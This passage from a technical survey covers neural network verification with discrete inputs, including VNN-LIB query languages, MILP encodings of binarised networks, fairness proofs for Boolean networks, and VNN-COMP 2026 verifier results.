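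| German Credit | 1,000 | 12 / 4 | 2 | 50 and 100 gates |
| Adult (income) | 46,033 | 4 / 3 | 2 | All |
| Law School | 21,982 | 5 / 4 | 2 | All |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 60,798 | 7 / 1 | 3 | All |
| Adult with five income classes | 195,665 | 4 / 3 | 5 | All |

For gender, the search also finished for one German Credit network with 150 gates per layer. It therefore solved about 130 of the 150 networks for each attribute. German Credit has the fewest records but the most features, which suggests that the number of inputs matters more than the amount of data.

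Each query took less than 10 seconds for a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit network with 50. Queries took longest near the threshold where the answer changes. The German Credit network was fair with respect to age at every confidence level.

Run time depended heavily on the size of the output layer, but adding gates to the earlier layers had little effect. A larger output layer allows more distinct confidence values and needs a larger sorting circuit. It also makes the network more accurate. On Adult, accuracy was 82.6% for networks with 300 gates in each earlier layer and 150 in the output layer, and 83.4% when the two sizes were swapped.

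For global robustness, the categories stay the same and only the numerical features may change. On Adult, when numerical features could differ by four or five bits, the network was robust at the confidence level that the search returned only because no legal input reached that level. Kresse and colleagues check that some input reaches the threshold to detect such cases.

### What the bits leave out

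Thermometer codes make the proof exact by grouping numerical values into ranges, which makes the classifier coarser. For German Credit, Kresse and colleagues used five ranges per numerical feature instead of up to 20. If weekly working hours from 1 to 99 were grouped into ranges of five, for example, the network could not tell 6 hours from 10 because they would share a code, even though 5 and 6 hours would have different codes.

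Such a code cannot express "at most one hour apart". With ε = 0, the query leaves out the pair with 5 and 6 hours. With ε = 1, it includes that pair but also people who work 1 and 10 hours. A proof for ε = 1 is therefore stronger than necessary, and a counterexample may involve people whose hours differ by up to nine. More thresholds would make the condition more precise but add bits to both copies of the input.

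This loss of precision affects the classifier and the choice of property, but the proof remains valid because the deployed network applies the same ranges. A proof about codes therefore covers every person who has those codes. The loss in accuracy seems small on these datasets. Kresse and colleagues report that even their smallest networks were at least as accurate as those of Athavale and colleagues, except on COMPAS, where their networks needed more than 100 gates per layer to reach that accuracy. Twenty ranges may be too few for features in which small differences matter.

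The method also requires training a new kind of network, so it cannot check an existing ReLU network. It is useful to someone who can choose the model with verification in mind.

### The cost of a binarised network

Binarised networks are a more common way to make a network Boolean. Their weights are −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs a bit indicating whether its weighted sum is at least 0. A binarised neuron can have hundreds of inputs, compared with two for a logic gate, which makes the neuron's linear relaxation very loose.

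Consider a neuron whose sum a can be any whole number from −100 to 100. A MILP represents its output bit δ with the big-M constraints

a ≥ −100(1 − δ) and a ≤ 101δ − 1.

These constraints are exact when δ is 0 or 1. If δ may be fractional, they allow any output from about 0.01 to 1 at a = 0, where the correct output is 1, and anything up to 0.99 at a = −1, where the correct output is 0. The relaxation therefore barely constrains the output near the point where it changes.

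In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) tested handwritten-digit classifiers with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons. They represented each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, so every counterexample is a valid image. They limited the sum of all pixel changes, counting a change from black to white in one pixel as 1.

They tightened the program one layer at a time. For each neuron, they first checked whether its output was the same for every allowed input, given what they already knew about the previous layer, and if so, they fixed the bit. They then looked for pairs of neurons that could not produce certain combinations of outputs, such as both being 1, and added an inequality to exclude each such combination. Each check involves only one layer and avoids big-M constraints for the neurons' outputs, so it is much easier than the full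 problem. The table gives results for the 445 queries on which they compared all versions, with a one-hour limit. The times and numbers of branches are shifted geometric means.

| Version of the program | Queries decided | Time | Branches explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic big-M constraints | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| With stronger inequalities for single neurons | 370 | 259 s | 9,501 |
| With fixed neurons | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
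| With fixed neurons and pair inequalities | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

For binarised networks, the stronger single-neuron inequalities that other researchers had proposed did not help, although similar inequalities had saved a lot of time in Anderson and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks. The gains came from facts about the whole layer under the given input limits.

Even the best version could verify only small changes. For the largest network, the average limit it could prove safe was 3.88, less than turning four of the 784 pixels from black to white. The basic program reached 2.17, and the older approach, which solved a separate program for each wrong class, reached 0.64. Combining the wrong classes into one program requires a binary variable for each, so that the solver can choose among them. A fairness query with several classes could use such variables to choose two different labels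 for x and x′.

Kim and Luedtke's results are for single images, not pairs of people. Tabular classifiers usually have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, but a fairness query would double the number of output bits in the program. Replacing real-valued weights and activations with Boolean ones simplifies the arithmetic, but the solver still has to search through combinations of neuron outputs. Kresse and colleagues' networks had at most 900 two-input gates in each copy, and their success may owe as much to this sparse structure as to the use of bits.

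## What query languages and current verifiers accept

Many of the results so far come from encodings written for one particular solver, but someone checking a trained network usually starts with an existing verifier and has to state the query in a language the verifier accepts. The common language is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the allowed inputs and the condition on the outputs. The network is stored in a separate file, normally in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks.

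### Listing values in VNN-LIB 1.0

A query in version 1.0 is a list of assertions about numbered variables, with X0, X1 and so on for the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on for the outputs. The variables have no types, so the language cannot declare that X0 is a whole number. The user has to list the permitted values instead. For a yes/no flag, the list has two entries:

```
(assert (or (and (<= X0 0.0) (>= X0 0.0))
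            (and (<= X0 1.0) (>= X0 1.0))))
```

Each pair of bounds fixes X0 to one value. For a one-hot group with k categories, the "or" needs k branches, and each branch fixes all k entries of the code.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the annual competition's rules allowed specifications to contain disjunctions on the inputs as well as on the outputs, so one query could cover several boxes. Because a legal code for a discrete input is a box of width zero, one query could also cover several legal codes.

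Listing the allowed values is practical when there are few of them, but not for amounts of money. The query file stays short even with many categorical inputs, because the user can write a separate assertion for each input. But a verifier that first converts the query into a single list of boxes would have to create a box for every combination of the inputs' values.

A shorter description of a one-hot group would require each entry to be 0 or 1 and the entries to sum to 1. Sources disagree on whether VNN-LIB 1.0 allows the sum. Roy and colleagues state that it has the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express. The *LinearizeNN* benchmark compares the outputs with a linear function of the inputs.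 Its proposers had to add connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, and they attributed this to a limitation of VNN-LIB.

The disagreement is less surprising given that version 1.0 never had a formal grammar. Roy and colleagues report that solver developers implemented incompatible variants of it. Listing the codes is safer because it needs only bounds, "and" and "or".

### Typed inputs in VNN-LIB 2.0

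Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB has a formal grammar and a type system. Daggitt (2025) announced it in December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. A query now begins by declaring each network's inputs and outputs, with a type and shape for each. The types come from ONNX, and the paper gives float64 and int32 as examples for inputs. A network can have several inputs of different types, and the verifier matches them by order to the inputs in the ONNX file.

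Four of the paper's rules determine how a query can combine discrete and continuous inputs:

- Both sides of a comparison, and all terms of a sum or product, must have the same type. The language does not convert between types, even from a 16-bit to a 32-bit floating-point number, where nothing could go wrong.
- The declared types must match those in the network's file.
- A counterexample must give each input a value of its declared type, so 1.5 is not an acceptable value for an int32 input.
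- A query may use the type "real" instead of the ONNX types, but then it must use it everywhere.

The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, although the deployed network rounds its results. Roy and colleagues added it because many existing solvers work this way and would otherwise violate the standard. In a real-valued query, the shapes must still match those in the network's file, but the types need not. A network whose file requires whole numbers can therefore receive 1.5 unless an assertion forbids it.

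A user must therefore choose between integer types and real arithmetic. If even one input is declared as int32, the whole query is about the network's floating-point behaviour, which most verifiers do not model. Declaring the inputs as "real" works with those verifiers, but the user must again list the discrete values, as in version 1.0.

### A query with a one-hot group and a continuous input

Without its integer term, the earlier example network is y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + 0.2t, and its output is at least 1 on every legal input. The following real-valued query tests whether the output can be 0.9 or less. A line with the version number comes before the query in the file.

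```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input x real [1,3])
  (declare-input t real [1,1])
  (declare-output y real [1,1]))

(assert (or
  (and (== x[0,0] 1.0) (== x[0,1] 0.0) (== x[0,2] 0.0))
  (and (== x[0,0] 0.0) (== x[0,1] 1.0) (== x[0,2] 0.0))
  (and (== x[0,0] 0.0) (== x[0,1] 0.0) (== x[0,2] 1.0))))
(assert (and (>= t[0,0] 0.0) (<= t[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= y[0,0] 0.9))
```

The query is unsatisfiable. Without the first assertion, x = (1/2, 1/2, 0) would be a spurious counterexample with y = 0. The last assertion uses "at most" instead of "less than" because the parser of Agate, a 2026 competition entrant, did not yet support strict inequalities.

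If the network's file declares x as an int32 input and the others as float32, the query can use those types. The first assertion can then require each entry of x to be at least 0 and at most 1, and the entries to sum to 1. It needs no "or" because the integer type excludes fractions. The next table summarises what the rules allow.

| What the query has to express | With ONNX types | With the type "real" |
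|---|---|---|
| An integer input between a and b | Two bounds | A list of all values |
| A one-hot group that the file stores as integers | Bounds and a sum | A list of codes |
| A one-hot group that the file stores as floating-point numbers | A list of codes | A list of codes |
| A linear constraint linking an integer input and a continuous one | Not directly | Yes |
| Real arithmetic inside the network | No | Yes |

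The third row probably describes most tabular classifiers, because training software commonly puts all features into one floating-point vector. For these networks, version 2.0 by itself does not shorten the query.

The fourth row follows from the ban on conversions. If "married" is an int32 flag and age is a float32 input, a query cannot contain age ≥ 16·married. It can instead contain "married equals 0 or age is at least 16.0", because each comparison uses only one type. This works well for a flag, but an integer with many values would need many cases.

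The rules also allow a solution that Roy and colleagues do not discuss. A query may declare several networks and compare their variables, so the user can add a small second network that only converts an int32 input to a float32 output, then require an input of the main network to equal that output. The main network's input can then take only whole-number values, although its type is still float32 and the deployed file is unchanged. The converted value can also appear in linear constraints with other float32 inputs. The verifier must support both the conversion and queries with several networks.

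Typed queries also include effects that real-valued queries leave out. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216, so if a network converts an amount of money from int32 to float32, some neighbouring amounts reach its first layer as the same number. ONNX does not yet have a formal semantics that defines such conversions in detail. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but Roy and colleagues found no announced release date.

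### Two copies of one network

Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so for a fairness query the user had to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the deployed one and cannot share bounds between the copies.

In version 2.0, the user declares the network twice and marks the second declaration as "equal-to" the first, which requires both to refer to the same file. The earlier conditions on two applicants, such as c = c′ and −ε ≤ n − n′ ≤ ε, become ordinary assertions. If the protected category is coded as a single number, s ≠ s′ is enough to make the applicants differ, because equality does not depend on how the categories are numbered.

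### What each verifier accepts

The next table compares the verifiers and solvers most relevant to mixed queries. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, instead compute sets that contain all possible outputs. "Not stated" means that the description in the competition report or in the research discussed earlier does not answer the question.

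| Verifier or solver | Integer inputs | "Or" over inputs | Linear constraints linking inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SMT solvers, such as Z3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General MILP solvers, such as Gurobi | Yes | Yes, with extra binary variables | Yes |
| SART, a MILP-based verifier | No, its problem definition has continuous inputs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marabou | No, Vinzent and colleagues added the integer search outside it | Not stated | Yes |
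| α,β-CROWN | Not stated | Part of the competition's format | Not stated, but see below |
| PyRAT | Not stated | Part of the competition's format | Yes |
| NNV | Not stated | Part of the competition's format | Not stated, but see below |

PyRAT's developers report extending it to version 2.0, with support for multiple inputs, multiple networks and relations between inputs. PyRAT represents sets as zonotopes, which can track such relations because they record how several quantities depend on the same underlying variables.

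The evidence for α,β-CROWN and NNV is indirect. The 2026 competition had a benchmark called *monotonic_acasxu*, available only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of it. Judging by its name, it compares two runs, with one input increased in the second, which requires a constraint between the inputs of the two network copies. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV each solved all 50 queries, but every query was satisfiable. The results therefore show that the tools can find counterexamples under such constraints, but not that they can prove properties.

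The general-purpose solvers in the table's first two rows accept everything a mixed query needs, but the user has to write out the whole network as formulas or linear constraints. A MILP-based verifier does this automatically but may accept only boxes as input sets, even though its solver could handle integers. Similarly, α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks and passes integer variables for the ReLUs to Gurobi, but its description does not mention integer variables for the inputs.

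NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, adapts the search method of SMT solvers to neural networks. When it finds that a combination of choices is impossible, it adds a rule that prevents the search from trying that combination again. Such rules could in principle also cover choices of categories, but NeuralSAT's developers do not describe that use.

### Accepting a query and solving it

A verifier may accept a query but be unable to answer it. Z3 accepts all the mixed queries in this section, but on its own it was too slow for most of the planning tasks described earlier.

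Verifiers can treat the same list of values in a VNN-LIB file differently. One may enumerate the values, while another starts with a relaxation and splits only where necessary.

Even a verifier that supports integer types may be slow or incomplete. For example, it may accept an int32 input and relax it to an interval. If it then finds a violation only at 1.5, it cannot report that point under version 2.0 and must keep searching or return "unknown". A tool that always stops at this stage would return "unknown" whenever restricting the input to integers changes the answer.

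### Competition benchmarks with discrete data

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification. The tools could read most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. None of the benchmarks described in their report has an input that the specification itself restricts to categories or integers. A few still involve discrete data or Boolean problems, and all five in the table below were also in the regular track in 2025.

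The table gives the number of correct verdicts in 2026. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second overall, mostly with an AI coding tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
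| *SAT ReLU* | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| *malbeware* (malware) | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 136 | 149 |
| *NN4Sys* (databases and video) | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 31 | 26 |
| *safeNLP* (sentences) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 899 | 823 |
| *ACAS Xu* | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 177 | 92 |

*ACAS Xu* avoids discrete inputs by using a separate network for each combination of their values. *safeNLP* replaces a finite set of rewordings with a box. Of its 1,080 queries, 662 are satisfiable, but the violating point doesn't have to correspond to a sentence. The counterexamples are correct answers to the competition's question, but some or all of them may be spurious for actual text.

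*NN4Sys* includes networks that predict where a database stores a record or how many records a search will return. A specification for the first kind pairs an interval of inputs with an interval of permitted outputs, and it covers every value in the input interval, including values no record could have. This is a mild relaxation if the inputs are ordered keys, like treating pixel brightness as continuous. Every verdict on this benchmark was a proof, so there were no spurious counterexamples.

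Many malware features are discrete, but the networks in the *malbeware* benchmark have about 4,000 inputs and some use convolutional layers, which suggests that they read files as images. They are not the classifiers that Robinette and colleagues verified. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the benchmark's specifications. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 queries without any splitting, so nearly all of them can be solved without searching through many combinations of discrete values.

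### Boolean formulas as a test of discrete search

*SAT ReLU* comes closest to a benchmark with discrete inputs. Edoardo Manino generated it from random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Each formula became a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The specification lets every input range from 0 to 1. It requires the first output to be at least 1, which means that all clauses are true, and the second to be at most 0, which only 0/1 inputs can achieve. The network encodes the 0/1 restriction with the kind of ReLU gadget described earlier, so the input constraint given to the verifier is an ordinary box.

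Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) decided all 100 queries. NNV, its Python successor n2v, and ACT found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas, but of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, ACT proved one and the other two proved none. Proofs are harder because the relaxed gadget excludes nothing until the verifier splits it.

SobolBox is the only entrant whose description mentions binary inputs. It has a mode for benchmarks with binary inputs, in which it rounds its sample points to bits and searches among them. It found 49 of the 50 satisfying assignments. In this mode it never answers "unsatisfiable", because a random search cannot rule out a violation.

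SuperSimple correctly reported 31 formulas as unsatisfiable, although bound propagation without splitting should not be able to prove any of them unsatisfiable if the clauses use the encoding described earlier. It also gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark. Rounding error could explain both results. The relaxed lower bound on the second output is exactly 0, so any upward error in that bound would look like a proof that the output is always positive. Ladner and colleagues do not discuss the cause or say how many of the wrong answers were "unsatisfiable".

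The perfect scores of four tools show that current verifiers can handle Boolean inputs when the network enforces the Boolean constraint. The scores are weaker evidence about difficult cases, because dedicated SAT solvers usually decide random 3SAT formulas with 100 variables in a fraction of a second. The networks also have a single hidden layer and no continuous inputs, so the benchmark does not test how a verifier divides its effort between discrete choices and other unstable ReLUs.

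### Exact inputs and tolerant outputs

Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples with small violations of any constraint. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, but allow the output to miss its condition by up to 0.0001.

How this affects discrete inputs depends on the encoding. If the specification lists the legal codes, a solver that returns 0.99999 instead of 1 has given a wrong answer, so a MILP-based verifier needs the rounding check described earlier before it reports a counterexample. In *SAT ReLU*, however, the condition that forces the inputs to 0 or 1 is part of the output, so an input very slightly off either value can pass within the tolerance and earn full points. The organisers do not use such a result to penalise another tool that answered "unsatisfiable".

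### What the rankings leave out

α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2026 with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). It had also won in 2025. Each benchmark contributes at most 100 points, so only *SAT ReLU* rewards a search over discrete inputs, and it accounts for about 4% of the maximum.

The competition rankings do not measure whether a verifier uses the simplex instead of the box for one-hot groups, how it chooses which category to split on, how it handles a long "or" over the inputs, or how its running time grows with the number of combinations. A low-ranked tool might therefore be the best choice for a credit model with a dozen categories. Two or three tabular benchmarks with one-hot inputs and known answers would begin to fill this gap, and version 2.0 can already express them.

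### A database of what solvers support

Version 2.0 includes a standard command for listing a verifier's capabilities, for example that it only supports queries about a single network. Daggitt explains that the standard also defines named subsets of the language, called logics and theories, so that developers can state which of them a verifier supports.

The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. An automatic process installs each registered release of a verifier, runs its "supports" command and records the output. Users can search the records with a Python program called vnnfilter, for example to find verifiers that support convolution layers and a certain level of arithmetic.

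The database's introductory documentation does not mention integer inputs or element types, so it is unclear whether a user can search for them. A record of integer support would show only that a verifier accepts such a query. A user can learn more by running two small tests, such as the query above and a version that asks for y ≤ 1. The first is unsatisfiable, and the second has a legal counterexample at x = (1, 0, 0) and t = 0. A verifier that ignores the list of codes will probably return an illegal point for at least one of the two queries.
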